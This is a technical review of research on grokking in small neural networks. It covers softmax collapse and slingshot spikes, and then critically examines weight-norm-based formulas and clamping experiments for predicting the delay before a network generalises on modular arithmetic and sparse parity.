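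The scores eventually grow too large for the computer's precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. When the correct answer's score is more than about 16 above the others, the computer therefore rounds its probability to exactly 1. The loss on that example and the gradient for the correct answer both become exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. To test whether this collapse stops learning, they set these gradients to zero in a network that was still generalising, and its progress stopped.

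They then prevented the collapse. Their replacement for softmax, StableMax, uses x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones in place of the exponential eˣ, so the numbers never become so unequal. A perceptron trained on 40% of the table for addition mod 113 stayed at chance with softmax but grokked with StableMax, without any weight decay. A second method, ⊥Grad, removes the part of each update that merely scales the weights:

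G_⊥ = G − (θ·G / θ·θ) θ

where θ is the vector of all weights. With this change networks generalised almost without delay, in one case within 400 iterations. Prieto and colleagues think that weight decay helps for a similar reason, because it pulls the weights back along the direction in which naïve loss minimisation pushes them.

They suspected that slingshots also come from softmax collapse but left the question open. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, answered it for training without weight decay. When they computed the loss in 64-bit precision and kept the rest of the network in 32-bit, the spikes disappeared.

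Liu, Cao and colleagues trace each spike to rounding. Normally, the gradients for all the answers add up to zero. Rounding removes the gradient for the correct answer but leaves tiny ones for the wrong answers, so the sum is no longer zero. The average of the last layer's weights then starts to drift, and this drift and the average of the features reinforce each other and grow exponentially. Eventually, for some examples, the correct answer's lead becomes too small for rounding to remove its gradient, and their gradients suddenly return. Adam has by then adapted to extremely small gradients, so it takes a step about 40 times larger than before, and the loss jumps to the level of random guessing. When the researchers forced the gradients to add up to zero throughout training, the spikes did not occur.

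These spikes may still help a network to generalise. In the paper's runs on modular division, each spike came with a jump in held-out accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. A network trained without weight decay may need such spikes, since plain gradient descent would take about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok, according to an estimate the paper cites. But a spike that comes with a rise in accuracy can at best indicate that rise as it happens, rather than predict it in advance.

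### What this means for the first 400 steps

The early oscillations are probably a different effect from slingshots. A slingshot requires most training examples to have reached softmax collapse, which takes long training and very large differences between scores. During most of the first 400 steps, the network is still learning the training set. Notsawo and colleagues also used a weight decay of 1 by default, which keeps the scores from growing freely. A more likely cause of the early oscillations is overshooting in steep directions of the loss landscape. Evidence that grokking doesn't require slingshots therefore removes one argument for the early signal, but it doesn't test the signal.

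Most researchers train their networks on batches, which creates a further obstacle. The loss curves of Notsawo and colleagues contain no sampling noise because they did not split the training set into batches, but Thilak and colleagues and Truong and colleagues did. The recorded loss then also fluctuates because some batches are harder than others, which adds spectral energy unrelated to the loss landscape. An experimenter could avoid this by measuring the loss on the full training set at every step, but the extra computation would no longer be negligible.

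None of the later slingshot studies described above measured the energy of the first few hundred steps. Howe included an oscillation feature among the baselines of a forecasting benchmark but did not report a separate score for it. The best evidence for the signal is still the similarity between the 2023 heat maps, and the learning rate and weight decay alone could explain that similarity.

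## Weight-norm decay as a clock for the delay

The weight norm might indicate when a network will generalise, whereas oscillations of the loss could at best indicate whether it will. Measuring the norm at every step takes little computation, and under weight decay the norm falls at a rate that depends mainly on two known settings, the learning rate η and the weight decay λ. If a network generalises once its norm has fallen to a certain level, the delay is the time the norm takes to reach that level.

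### Why the norm might matter

Liu and colleagues developed this idea in *Omnigrok* by training networks at a series of fixed weight norms, scaling the weights back to the chosen norm after every update. The training loss plotted against the norm is L-shaped, high for very small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. The held-out loss is U-shaped because a network generalises poorly when its norm is too small or too large.

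A network that starts with a large weight norm, w₀, soon fits the training data, and weight decay then slowly pulls the norm down towards the bottom of the U. The critical norm, w_c, is the weight norm at which a freely trained network of a given configuration generalises. The decay from w₀ to w_c takes log(w₀/w_c)/λ, where log is the natural logarithm and time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. Halving λ should therefore double the delay.

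Liu and colleagues checked this on a toy problem. They trained a small student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, which had the same shape and random weights, on 100 random inputs. The student's weights started at twice their usual size. For weight decay λ from 0.03 to 1, the time to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on λ, while the time to reach 95% held-out accuracy was inversely proportional to it. A student whose weights started at half their usual size generalised quickly with or without weight decay.

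The critical norm may change during training. Liu and colleagues argue that it is lower when the network represents its inputs in a well-organised way. If the network represents the numbers in order along a line, its later layers have to distinguish about p cases to add two numbers, compared with about p² if the representation is random. As the representation improves, the weight norm therefore has further to fall to reach the critical value.

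### Deriving the delay

Suppose the gradient vanishes after memorisation. Each update then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, so V, the sum of the squared weights, shrinks by the square of that factor:

V_new = (1 − ηλ)² · V_old

After n steps, V = V_mem · (1 − ηλ)²ⁿ, where V_mem is its value at memorisation. For small x, log(1 − x) is approximately −x, so log V falls by about 2ηλ per step. If the network generalises when V reaches a threshold V*, then

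T_grok − T_mem ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2ηλ)

The critical norm is the square root of V*. The formula in *Omnigrok* has no factor of 2 because it uses the norm instead of its square, but the two formulas agree.

With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, V loses 0.2% per step and halves about every 350 steps. The delay depends on the logarithm of the starting value, V_mem, so V_mem affects it much less than η and λ do. Doubling V_mem adds about 350 steps however long the delay is, while halving η or λ doubles the delay.

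The gradient is never exactly zero, but for plain gradient descent the formula remains accurate if the gradient is small enough. The norm's decay corresponds to the slow phase in Boursier and colleagues' theorem. According to Truong and colleagues, Muşat and colleagues (2025) describe that phase as a search for the smallest weights that keep the training loss at zero. The derivation does not give V*, so experimenters have to measure or estimate it.

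### A stopping rule based on the norm

In March 2026, Truong and colleagues proposed what they call the Norm-Separation Delay Law. Up to a constant factor, the delay should equal

log(V_mem / V_post) / γ

where V_post is the value of V after grokking and γ is the rate at which V shrinks per step. They also argue that there can be no delay unless V_mem is larger than V_post. An experimenter would use the law as follows:

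1. Wait until training accuracy reaches 99% and record V_mem.
2. Record V for another 100 steps and fit the curve V = A·bᵗ + C. This gives γ = 1 − b, and C serves as an estimate of V_post.
3. If V_mem is at most twice C, consider grokking unlikely, and stop the run or raise λ.
4. Otherwise, calculate the delay from the formula.
5. Train for 1.5 times the predicted delay. If the network still hasn't generalised, raise λ.

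In a test on 60 seeds of addition mod 97, all with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the formula's mean absolute error was 34.6%. The formula overestimated the delay in 57 of the 60 runs, with a mean signed error of +34.1%, and every prediction was within a factor of two of the actual delay. A budget of 1.5 times the prediction would therefore have been long enough for these runs. But all of them generalised, so the test can't show whether the rule would stop runs that never generalise.

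Since all 60 runs share one configuration, a natural baseline is to predict each seed's delay from the average of the others. Truong and colleagues list the results for ten of the seeds. Averaging the other nine delays gives a mean error of 13%, while the formula gives 31%. Scaling the formula's predictions down to remove their bias still leaves an error of about 16%. Across the ten seeds, the formula's predictions are uncorrelated with the actual delays (r = 0.02).

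This is because V_mem hardly differs between seeds. In nine of the ten runs, it was between 3,825 and 3,944. Decay at a rate of 2ηλ would cover that range in only 15 steps, but the delays in those runs differed by up to 600 steps.

It is also doubtful that these were forecasts. For the ten seeds, Truong and colleagues fitted the decay up to T_grok and used the norm at the end of the run, neither of which an experimenter knows at memorisation. They do not say whether the 60-seed test used the 100-step fit instead. Forecasting from that fit would be much harder, because pure weight decay removes only 18% of V in 100 steps at these settings, and the experimenter would have to extrapolate to a final value more than 90% below V_mem.

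The published predictions don't match the stated formula either. In a separate experiment with p = 97, the average V_mem was 4,297, the average V_post was 307, and the fitted γ was about 0.00145. The formula then gives a delay of 1,820 steps, but Truong and colleagues list 1,322, which comes from dividing by 2ηλ = 0.002 instead of γ. Dividing by 2ηλ also reproduces their listed predictions to within 1% for all seven moduli in that experiment. The actual delay at p = 97 was 950 steps, so the stated formula overestimates it by over 90%.

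The factor of 2 also reverses their conclusion that AdamW shrinks the weights 41% faster than weight decay alone. They compare a fitted γ of about 0.0014 with ηλ = 0.001, but V shrinks at 2ηλ = 0.002 under weight decay alone, so AdamW was about 30% slower.

### Does the norm ratio explain differences between tasks?

The law predicts delays better across configurations than across seeds. In the experiment with seven moduli, the correlation between predicted and actual delays was 0.91 over 49 runs. The average delay fell from 2,086 steps at p = 53 to 585 at p = 127, while the prediction fell from 1,679 to 1,004. The predicted order is right, but the range is much too narrow. Because the law underestimates the delay at p = 53 and overestimates it at p = 127, the overestimates at p = 97 do not show that it is conservative in general.

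With p = 97, Truong and colleagues found an average delay of 3,320 steps for multiplication, about 3.5 times as long as for addition. They attribute the longer delay to multiplication's higher V_mem (9,622). But log(V_mem/V_post) was only about 20% higher than for addition, and V shrank slightly faster, so the law explains very little of the difference in delay.

They also tested sparse parity, a task without a delay. The network classifies a string of zeros and ones by whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd. In all 15 runs, it generalised at least as early as it memorised, and V was higher at the end than at memorisation. This is consistent with their claim that a delay requires the norm to fall.

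Their weight-decay sweep fits the rule less well. At λ = 2, the average V was about 600 both at memorisation and at the end, so there was no gap between the two, yet three of the ten seeds eventually generalised. An experimenter following the rule would have stopped those runs or raised λ further, and no seed generalised at λ = 5.

### Correcting the rate for AdamW

In May 2026, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, proposed a second formula:

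T_grok − T_mem ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

A first passage is the moment when a changing quantity first reaches a given level, in this case V*. The correction factor κ is the measured rate at which V shrinks, divided by 2ηλ. In a one-layer transformer the median κ was 0.24, so V shrank at about a quarter of the rate that weight decay alone would produce.

AdamW slows the decay because it rescales the gradient steps, so they can still move each weight by up to about η even when the gradients are tiny. If each of the transformer's roughly 220,000 weights moved by the full η = 0.001, the combined step would have a length of 0.47, compared with about 0.11 for the weight-decay step at memorisation. The actual steps are smaller and partly random, but they can offset much of the decay.

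They also make V level off above zero. Truong and colleagues measured κ by fitting a straight line to log V, which underestimates the initial rate if the curve flattens. When they allowed for a floor, κ rose from 0.30 to 0.55 for the transformer at p = 97. This also explains part of the gap between 0.24 and the value of about 0.7 implied by their March experiments, where the fitted curve included a floor.

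The factor depends on the type of network. It was 0.21 for a multilayer perceptron, and 0.37 and 0.18 for two versions of a two-layer transformer that differ in normalisation and other details. Truong and colleagues have no way of calculating it, so anyone applying the formula to a new network must first train some runs until they generalise.

For their main test, they took κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501 (a critical norm of 50) from ten runs with η = 0.001, λ = 1 and p = 97. V* is the median V when held-out accuracy reaches 50%, although they define T_grok by 99% accuracy.

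A typical run at these settings has a V_mem of about 11,900:

- V_mem/V* is 11,900/2,501 = 4.76, and its logarithm is 1.56.
- Without the correction, the delay would be 1.56/0.002 = 780 steps.
- With the correction, it is 780/0.252, or about 3,100 steps.

In one set of runs at these settings, the network memorised the training set at about step 200 and generalised at about step 3,000, a delay of 2,800 steps.

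### How new were the test runs?

Truong and colleagues kept κ and V* fixed, measured V_mem in each new run, and predicted its delay. Their measure of accuracy is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. They report it for three sets of runs, each of which contains the previous one: 17.7% for 26 runs, 18.0% for 34 and 23.3% for 46. Their results for individual configurations make it possible to separate the runs added at each stage:

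| Runs added | Number | MAPE of these runs | MAPE of all runs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, addition mod 97, other values of η or λ | 26 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| Multilayer perceptron, addition mod 97 | 8 | 19% | 18.0% |
| Transformer, addition with other moduli | 12 | 38% | 23.3% |

The predictions in the first row are impressive because the longest delay among the 26 runs was 41 times the shortest. An experimenter could also make these predictions at T_mem, before most of the run has happened.

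The perceptron runs, which Truong and colleagues describe as a test of transfer to another architecture, are a weaker test than that description suggests, because the ten calibration runs already included four perceptrons. Three others were transformers trained on multiplication, and only three were transformers trained on addition. The perceptron runs therefore show that the formula works for new values of λ on an architecture already used to set its constants.

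The constants transfer badly to a different two-layer transformer. Its V_mem was about 2,570, barely above the threshold of 2,501, so the formula would predict a delay of about 60 steps. The actual delays must have been over 200 steps, because Truong and colleagues fitted the decay between 100 steps after memorisation and 100 steps before generalisation. One seed in their March paper had a V_mem of 2,256, already below the threshold, but took another 1,000 steps to generalise.

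The largest errors come from new moduli. At p = 53, the MAPE is 67% in the main text and 69.5% in the appendix. With a typical V_mem of about 7,300, the formula predicts a delay of 2,100 steps, but the median T_grok was 8,100. The prediction is too low partly because V* was only about 1,200, less than half the calibrated value, but even the correct V* would raise it only to about 3,600 steps.

All 46 test runs generalised, so they again provide no false-alarm rate. At λ = 0.01, Truong and colleagues saw no grokking within 50,000 steps. With the same V_mem as in the worked example, their formula would predict a delay of about 310,000 steps for such runs, so these runs are best treated as censored.

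### How much does the early measurement add?

The formula combines settings that the experimenter chose with one measurement from the run, V_mem. Its accuracy could come almost entirely from the settings. When Truong and colleagues related the outcome to each term separately, R² was 0.98 for η, 0.99 for λ, and 0.08 for the norm ratio, log(V_mem/V_post). The ratio may have varied too little to have a visible effect, so the low value does not refute the law, but a term that hardly varies can't contribute much to a forecast.

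A simpler formula, which doesn't require measuring V_mem, assumes that T_grok is inversely proportional to ηλ. T_grok was about 3,000 steps at the calibration settings, which gives T_grok = 3/(ηλ). This formula's predictions differ from the median T_grok at the nine other combinations of η and λ by 23% on average. The first-passage formula has an error of 17.7% at those settings, even though it was tested on individual runs, which are harder to predict than medians. Measuring V_mem therefore seems to help a little.

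Even this gain might not require a measurement. The product T_grok · ηλ was 2.8 at λ = 2 but between 4.4 and 4.9 for λ from 0.1 to 0.3. In the March experiments, V_mem was higher when weight decay was weaker, which would lengthen the delay in this way. A formula with a slightly larger exponent on λ could capture the same pattern, and it could be computed before training starts.

Truong and colleagues propose setting V* to a fixed share of V_mem, which would remove the need for the measurement. They found that V* varies between configurations but is usually about 20% of V_mem in the one-layer transformer. If the share were fixed, V_mem/V* would be constant and the formula would reduce to a number divided by ηλ. It would then predict the same delay for every modulus unless κ changed, but the median T_grok was 8,100 steps at p = 53 and 2,600 at p = 113.

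The dependence on ηλ also varies between experiments. When Truong and colleagues reduced η from 0.002 to 0.0001 in their May experiments, T_grok rose by a factor of 21, almost exactly the expected factor of 20. The same change in their March experiments raised it by a factor of about 120. The networks had the same basic dimensions, but the March runs used batches and a larger training fraction. In Kataria's 384 perceptron configurations, T_grok depended much less on η and λ than the law predicts.

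### The weights also have to change direction

In many networks, shrinking all the weights by the same factor rescales the scores without changing the answers. Uniform shrinking alone therefore can't correct these networks' wrong answers on the held-out data, so the proportions between the weights have to change too.

Truong and colleagues measure this change by the angle α between the current weights and the weights at memorisation, treating each set of weights as a vector. In their main configuration, held-out accuracy reached 50% when α was about 47 degrees. When they froze the norm or switched off weight decay after memorisation, α stayed near 12 degrees and the network did not generalise within 30,000 steps.

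They derive a minimum angle in four steps:

1. Split the weights into a part along their old direction and a part at right angles to it. The second part has length √V · sin α.
2. Assume that scores change in proportion to small changes in the weights. If G is the greatest sensitivity of a score, the sideways movement changes the gap between two scores by at most 2G · √V · sin α.
3. Let M be the gap that the network has to close to correct enough of its held-out answers. Then 2G · √V · sin α must be at least M.
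4. Since V does not rise above V_mem, sin α must be at least M / (2G · √V_mem).

Truong and colleagues report that this gives 47 degrees, matching the observed angle. However, with their estimates of about 800 for M, 22 for 2G and 109 for √V_mem, M/(2G√V_mem) is 0.33, not 0.73 as they write, and the angle is about 19 degrees. They get 47 degrees in the main text by using G = 10 and omitting the factor of 2. A minimum of 19 degrees is still compatible with the experiments, but it does not predict the observed angle.

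Across five moduli, sin α at the transition was almost exactly proportional to 1/√V_mem. Truong and colleagues used only the value for p = 89 to predict an angle of 47.2 degrees for p = 97, and they measured 47.8. Over 12 configurations, the angle ranged from 44 degrees at p = 113 to 73 degrees at p = 53. They also note that all 36 runs passed the transition angle before T_grok, but this is weak evidence because they defined that angle at 50% accuracy and T_grok at 99%.

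The change in the weights' direction makes it less clear that norm decay sets the delay. Truong and colleagues fitted a characteristic time to each change and found about 1,200 steps for the norm and about 4,800 for the direction. In one appendix, they therefore conclude that the change in direction limits the speed of grokking. In another, they contradict their measurements by calling the shrinking of the norm the slower process.

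They also tried to shorten the delay by multiplying all weights by 0.9 at memorisation in three runs, which cuts V by 19% without changing the direction of the weight vector. The first-passage formula implies that this should shorten the delay by about 420 steps, but the median change was an increase of 80 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from −353 to +419. Three runs are very few, but the result fits the idea that the norm matters mainly because, in an ordinary run, it falls while the direction changes.

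The angle does not yet give a better forecast. An experimenter can track α during a run, but Truong and colleagues have no formula for how quickly it grows, so knowing the required angle is not enough to predict when the run will reach it.

### The limit set by random variation

Truong and colleagues estimate that T_grok has a coefficient of variation of about 20% between seeds, and they treat this as a lower limit on the error. Their estimate comes from the ten calibration runs, which mix two types of network and two tasks, so it may partly reflect those differences. But the delay had a similar coefficient of variation, 19%, in their 60 runs of a single configuration.

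This floor must be converted before it can be compared with a MAPE. If delays are normally distributed with a coefficient of variation of 20%, predicting the true average for each configuration would give a mean absolute error of about 16%. The error of 17.7% on the first 26 runs is therefore close to the best a formula could achieve without information about the seed. The floor also differs between set-ups, since Kataria found a median variation of only 8% between seeds.

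There is no sign that the first-passage formula beats the floor, although in principle it could, because V_mem differs slightly between seeds. Truong and colleagues trained 29 seeds of a two-layer transformer, recalibrated κ and V* on 20 of them, and predicted when the other nine would reach 95% held-out accuracy, with an error of 15.5%. The times had a coefficient of variation of 18%, so predicting the average every time would probably have given an error of about 14%.

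They used 95% accuracy in this test because the usual threshold of 99% gave very different results. All 29 seeds reached 95% between steps 2,040 and 4,240. In nine of them, V then fell too far and slowly grew back, while accuracy mostly stayed between 95% and 98%. These seeds took between 5,700 and 46,880 steps to reach 99%. The shrinking norm can at best predict when accuracy first becomes high, not this second delay.

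Seeds seem to differ more in their rate of decay than in their starting point. When Truong and colleagues gave each of the 29 runs its own κ, the error fell to 5.1%. But they measured κ over almost the whole interval up to generalisation, so this was not a forecast. The method could forecast the delay only if the decay rate in the first few hundred steps after memorisation predicted the rate for the rest of the run.

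## When the weight norm stops predicting the delay

The norm formulas predict the delay fairly well for small networks trained with AdamW, but this doesn't show that the norm causes the delay. Weight decay could shrink the norm and bring about generalisation through separate mechanisms that happen to proceed at similar rates. If so, a forecaster could rely on the norm only while the training recipe stayed the same, because it might stop predicting the delay with a different type of network or regularisation.

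The weight norm may not account for the effect of the training fraction on the delay. In a series of experiments from June 2026, changing the training fraction changed the critical norm by only 1–2%. But halving the training fraction made T_grok about four times as long in Kataria's sweep. Under the first-passage formula, this would have to come from a higher norm at memorisation or a slower decay. In the main configuration of Truong and colleagues, V_mem/V* was 4.76, and the predicted delay is proportional to the logarithm of this ratio. At the same decay rate, a delay four times as long would need a ratio of 4.76⁴, or about 510, so V_mem would have to be over 100 times as large.

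### Clamping the norm

In the June experiments, researchers tested the role of the norm by controlling it. They trained a perceptron on 40% of the addition table mod 59, with λ = 1, and measured a critical norm of 54.6. They then repeated the runs with the same initial weights and data, but from a set point in training after memorisation, they rescaled all the weights after every update to keep the norm at ρ times the critical norm (62.8 for ρ = 1.15).

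The networks generalised at every norm the experimenters imposed, including those with ρ above 1, but much later at higher norms. A network therefore does not have to come down to the critical norm to generalise. The table gives the median T_grok over 16 seeds for the lowest and highest of four learning rates.

| ρ | Norm | T_grok at η = 0.001 | T_grok at η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
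| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

For ρ between 0.85 and 1.15, the experimenters fitted an exponential law:

T_grok ∝ exp(7.5 ρ)

Raising ρ by 0.1 should therefore roughly double T_grok, and raising it from 1.00 to 1.15 should multiply T_grok by exp(7.5 × 0.15), or about 3.1. At η = 0.001, the larger increase would raise T_grok from 4,077 steps to about 12,600, and the measured median is 13,426.

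The exponent was similar for other moduli, between 7.1 and 7.9 for four values of p from 41 to 71. The critical norm grew with the modulus, roughly as p^0.44. A forecaster who measures the critical norm at one modulus and uses it at another will therefore get the wrong ρ, even if the exponent is the same for both.

The runs at ρ = 1.00 were a control for the rescaling. They generalised at about the same time as freely trained networks, so the repeated rescaling did not slow the runs at higher norms. They also show that reaching the critical norm does not trigger generalisation. The median run at ρ = 0.85 generalised at step 1,492, so the clamp must have started before then. At ρ = 1.00, the typical network therefore spent more than 2,500 steps at its critical norm before it generalised, whereas the first-passage formula predicts no further delay once the norm reaches that value.

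The norm seems to affect how fast a network moves towards the generalising solution. The critical norm is the norm a freely trained network happens to have when it reaches that solution.

### Why a high norm looked like a barrier

The exponential law overestimates T_grok at high norms. Under the law, raising ρ from 1.15 to 1.30 should again multiply T_grok by 3.1, to about 41,000 steps at η = 0.001, but the measured median was 27,925.

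Some of the runs at ρ = 1.30 had not generalised when the experimenters stopped them at step 30,000. With a limit of 160,000 steps, every seed generalised before step 47,000, but the median was still 29% below the exponential prediction, so censoring does not explain the gap. At p = 41, the median was 61% below the prediction. In a finer sweep with ten values of ρ, the law held up to about 1.25. The experimenters have not derived either the exponent or this saturation from theory, so nobody knows how T_grok behaves at much higher norms.

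An earlier version of the experiment stopped at 20,000 steps. At η = 0.001, no seed with ρ = 1.30 had generalised by then, and the experimenters concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. However, all the runs that supported this conclusion were censored at the step limit. By step 30,000, at least 12 of the 16 seeds had generalised.

A weight norm can also be too low for generalisation. At p = 31, networks held at 0.85 times their critical norm memorised the training data, but their held-out accuracy rose slowly and they did not generalise within the limit. This fits the U-shaped held-out loss as a function of weight norm in *Omnigrok*.

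### Rescaling the weights once

The experimenters also rescaled the weights once and then let training continue normally. Across values of ρ from 0.70 to 1.30, the median T_grok changed by a factor of only 1.2, whereas holding the norm at values from 0.90 to 1.15 changed the median by a factor of 7.3. After a single rescaling, the optimiser soon brings the norm back to its usual course, so the network spends little time at the new value. Starting with small weights had no lasting effect for the same reason.

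This is probably also why Truong and colleagues saw no clear effect when they multiplied all weights by 0.9 at memorisation. In the first-passage formula, the delay depends on the norm at a single moment, T_mem, but in the clamping experiments it depended on the norm throughout the plateau. A forecaster who measures the norm only at T_mem has to assume that nothing will disturb the norm's later course.

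### Freezing the norm at memorisation

Truong and colleagues tried a more extreme intervention in their May 2026 runs. At memorisation, they froze the norm in three runs and switched off weight decay in three others, where the norm then grew. None of the six generalised within 30,000 steps, while all three ordinary runs generalised after about 2,000 to 4,000. They concluded that the norm must shrink for a network to generalise.

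The clamping experiments seem to contradict this conclusion, since those networks generalised while their norm stayed constant, but the two sets of results may still be compatible. The frozen norm was about 109 and the critical norm about 50, so ρ was about 2.2. In the perceptron, a ρ of only 1.30 made T_grok almost seven times as long. At 2.2, a delay about ten times the usual one would be enough to exceed 30,000 steps. Applied literally, the exponential law would give some 20 million steps, but the saturation makes that figure meaningless. The three frozen runs are therefore best treated as censored.

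The same applies to the three runs without weight decay. Power and colleagues trained a transformer without weight decay that generalised after nearly a million steps, more than 30 times the step limit in the freeze experiments.

One weakness of the comparison is that the transformer in the freeze experiments contained LayerNorm, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, and the perceptron did not. The exponential law may not apply to a network with LayerNorm at all. Running the frozen networks for several hundred thousand steps would help show whether a high norm delays generalisation in them or prevents it.

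### Networks with LayerNorm

If all the weights feeding into a LayerNorm double, the signals double too, but LayerNorm scales them back. The norm of those weights can therefore change without affecting the network's output.

This appeared in the June experiments on a one-layer attention model, which is similar to a small transformer. With LayerNorm, the total weight norm at generalisation had a coefficient of variation of 15–17% across training fractions, compared with 1–2% in the perceptron. The output layer comes after the last LayerNorm, so its norm still sets the size of the network's scores. That layer's norm alone had a coefficient of variation of only 3–5%.

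The output layer's norm was nearly the same whenever a network generalised, but changing it had only a limited effect on the delay. Holding it above its usual value lengthened T_grok by a factor of two at most, and holding the norm of an earlier group of weights had a similar effect.

When the experimenters removed LayerNorm from the attention model, T_grok again followed the exponential law, with an exponent of about 15.5, twice that of the perceptron. The median T_grok rose from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 6,608 at 1.00 and 73,966 at 1.15. Raising ρ by 0.1 would multiply T_grok by about 4.7 in this model and by 2.1 in the perceptron. A small error in the critical norm therefore produces a larger forecast error for the attention model. As with κ, a forecaster has to measure the exponent separately for each type of network.

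Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) found an even sharper effect of LayerNorm in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* They trained a transformer on 20% of the table for addition mod 117 and regularly rescaled its weights to their initial norm. The network generalised quickly on every seed without LayerNorm, but the rescaling stopped it from generalising at all when LayerNorm was present.

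They attribute the failure to the attention mechanism, which controls how much each part of the input influences the others. LayerNorm makes the inputs to this mechanism much larger, so attention tends to concentrate on very few parts and becomes hard to train. An unconstrained network can correct this by shrinking certain weights, which a fixed norm prevents. Applying weight decay to the scale factors inside LayerNorm restored generalisation. A similar problem may have occurred in the freeze experiments, although Truong and colleagues fixed only the total norm, so the network could still shrink some layers and enlarge others.

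### Two results on sparse parity

The May and June experiments also gave different results on sparse parity. In May, as in March, Truong and colleagues found no delay, and their perceptron reached 99% accuracy on both training and held-out data within 100 steps. The perceptron in the June experiments did grok.

The amount of data may explain the difference. In May, the strings had 20 positions, three of which mattered, and the training set had 2,048 examples. There are only 1,140 ways to choose the three positions, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so the training set contained far more information than was needed to identify the rule. The delay also tends to disappear on modular arithmetic when there is plenty of data. The June perceptron also differed in receiving the bits directly, without an embedding layer (a table of learned vectors for the input symbols).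 The zero delay in May therefore doesn't generalize to parity as a whole.

In the June parity runs, a fourfold change in the learning rate changed T_grok about fourfold but changed the weight norm at generalisation by only 3%. That norm did depend on the amount of training data, which it does not in modular addition. The experimenters suggest that parity has many generalising solutions with different norms, while modular addition has essentially one.

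They see a second difference between the tasks. On parity, holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening weight decay. On modular addition, they say, no value of weight decay produces the slow, high-norm runs that the clamp produced. But they tried only values of λ from 1 to 8 on that task, and weaker decay usually leaves the norm higher, so the two tasks may differ less than they think.

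### Regularisation that doesn't shrink the norm

Other researchers argue that the norm is the wrong quantity to watch. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with other penalties, including the L1 penalty and the nuclear norm. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many weights to exactly zero. The nuclear norm favours weight matrices that use few independent directions.

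A perceptron trained on 40% of the table for addition mod 97 grokked with either penalty, and weaker penalties or lower learning rates made the delay longer. With the L1 penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose after memorisation and the network still generalised, so a forecaster waiting for the norm to fall would have missed the generalisation. Truong and colleagues' claim that a delay requires a falling norm therefore doesn't extend to the L1 penalty, since their proof assumes weight decay.

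The team proved that, under certain conditions, the slow phase of training takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηβ), where β is the strength of the penalty. The norm formulas contain a similar factor, 1/(ηλ), but depend differently on the starting point. Once the gradient of the loss is negligible, an L1 penalty shrinks each weight by a fixed amount per step, ηβ, instead of a fixed percentage. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.00001, a superfluous weight of 0.1 takes 100,000 steps to reach zero, and one of 0.2 takes 200,000. Because this time is proportional to the weight's size, replacing the ordinary norm with the L1 norm in the logarithmic formula would not be enough to correct it.

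Notsawo and colleagues also found a case in which the norm falls but the model never generalises. The task was to recover 100 unknown numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With an L1 penalty, the model fitted the measurements first and found the right numbers much later. With large initial weights and only weight decay, the error on the unknown numbers dropped abruptly as the norm fell, then levelled off well above zero, so a forecast based on the falling norm would have wrongly predicted generalisation. Many sets of numbers fit the 30 measurements, and the one with the smallest ordinary norm is generally not the one with the most zeros.

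The clamping results don't conflict with this, because those experiments all used weight decay. But they show that a forecaster must know which property of the weights leads to generalisation on a given task, and whether the training method favours it.

### Networks with equal norms and unequal delays

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2025), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, compared networks with the same weight norm but different structures. They took a network that had generalised, kept only a sparse subset of its connections, and trained this subnetwork again. It generalised faster than dense networks with the same L1 and L2 norms.

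The norm alone therefore can't determine the delay. The exponential law could still hold if the subnetwork is a different configuration with its own critical norm, because two networks with equal norms could then have different values of ρ. But this would make the norm a weaker early signal. Two runs with the same norm at the same step could have very different delays, and the experimenter would learn a configuration's critical norm only after a run of it had generalised.

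### The effective learning rate

Lyle and colleagues propose that the norm matters mainly because it determines how much each update changes the network. A step of a given length turns a short weight vector further than a long one. For optimisers such as Adam, they define the effective learning rate as η divided by the norm. In their view, weight decay speeds up grokking because it keeps this ratio high.

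In their transformer without LayerNorm, the learning rate affected grokking more than weight decay did. In another experiment, they trained a network for several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking and then raised it. The network generalised when the rate was raised to 0.01 but not when it was raised to 0.001. They could start grokking this way at any point, so a predicted T_grok holds only if the learning-rate schedule stays as planned.

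We can use the clamping table to test whether the effective learning rate is the whole explanation. The runs with ρ = 1.30 and η = 0.008 had an effective rate of 0.008/71.0, about five times that of the runs with ρ = 0.85 and η = 0.001. If the effective rate alone determined the delay, the first group would have generalised sooner, but it took 16,893 steps and the second took 1,492. In that perceptron, the norm must also affect the delay in some other way.

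The explanation by Lyle and colleagues is more plausible for networks with LayerNorm. When the size of the weights doesn't affect the output, the norm can influence training only through the relative size of the updates. Changing the norm should then have modest effects, like the factor of two in the attention model. The definition of the effective learning rate is exact only for such networks, which do not include the perceptron.

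### When the timing is predictable

In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) tried to give a general condition for when a norm-based forecast can work. They extend the delay law from memorisation to any shortcut, such as recognising the object in a photo by its background. Their condition, clean norm separation, requires a measure that is 1 for every shortcut solution and 0 for every solution that uses the real features. The measure must also rise or fall steadily with the norm, and its switch from 1 to 0 must be short compared with the delay.

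One test of the law used photos with coloured borders that matched the correct label in 95% of the training images. The law predicts a delay proportional to 1/λ, but over seven values of λ, the delay's correlation with 1/λ was −0.43, so even the predicted direction was wrong. The paper attributes this to a lack of clean separation and gives the task a score of 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 1 for modular arithmetic.

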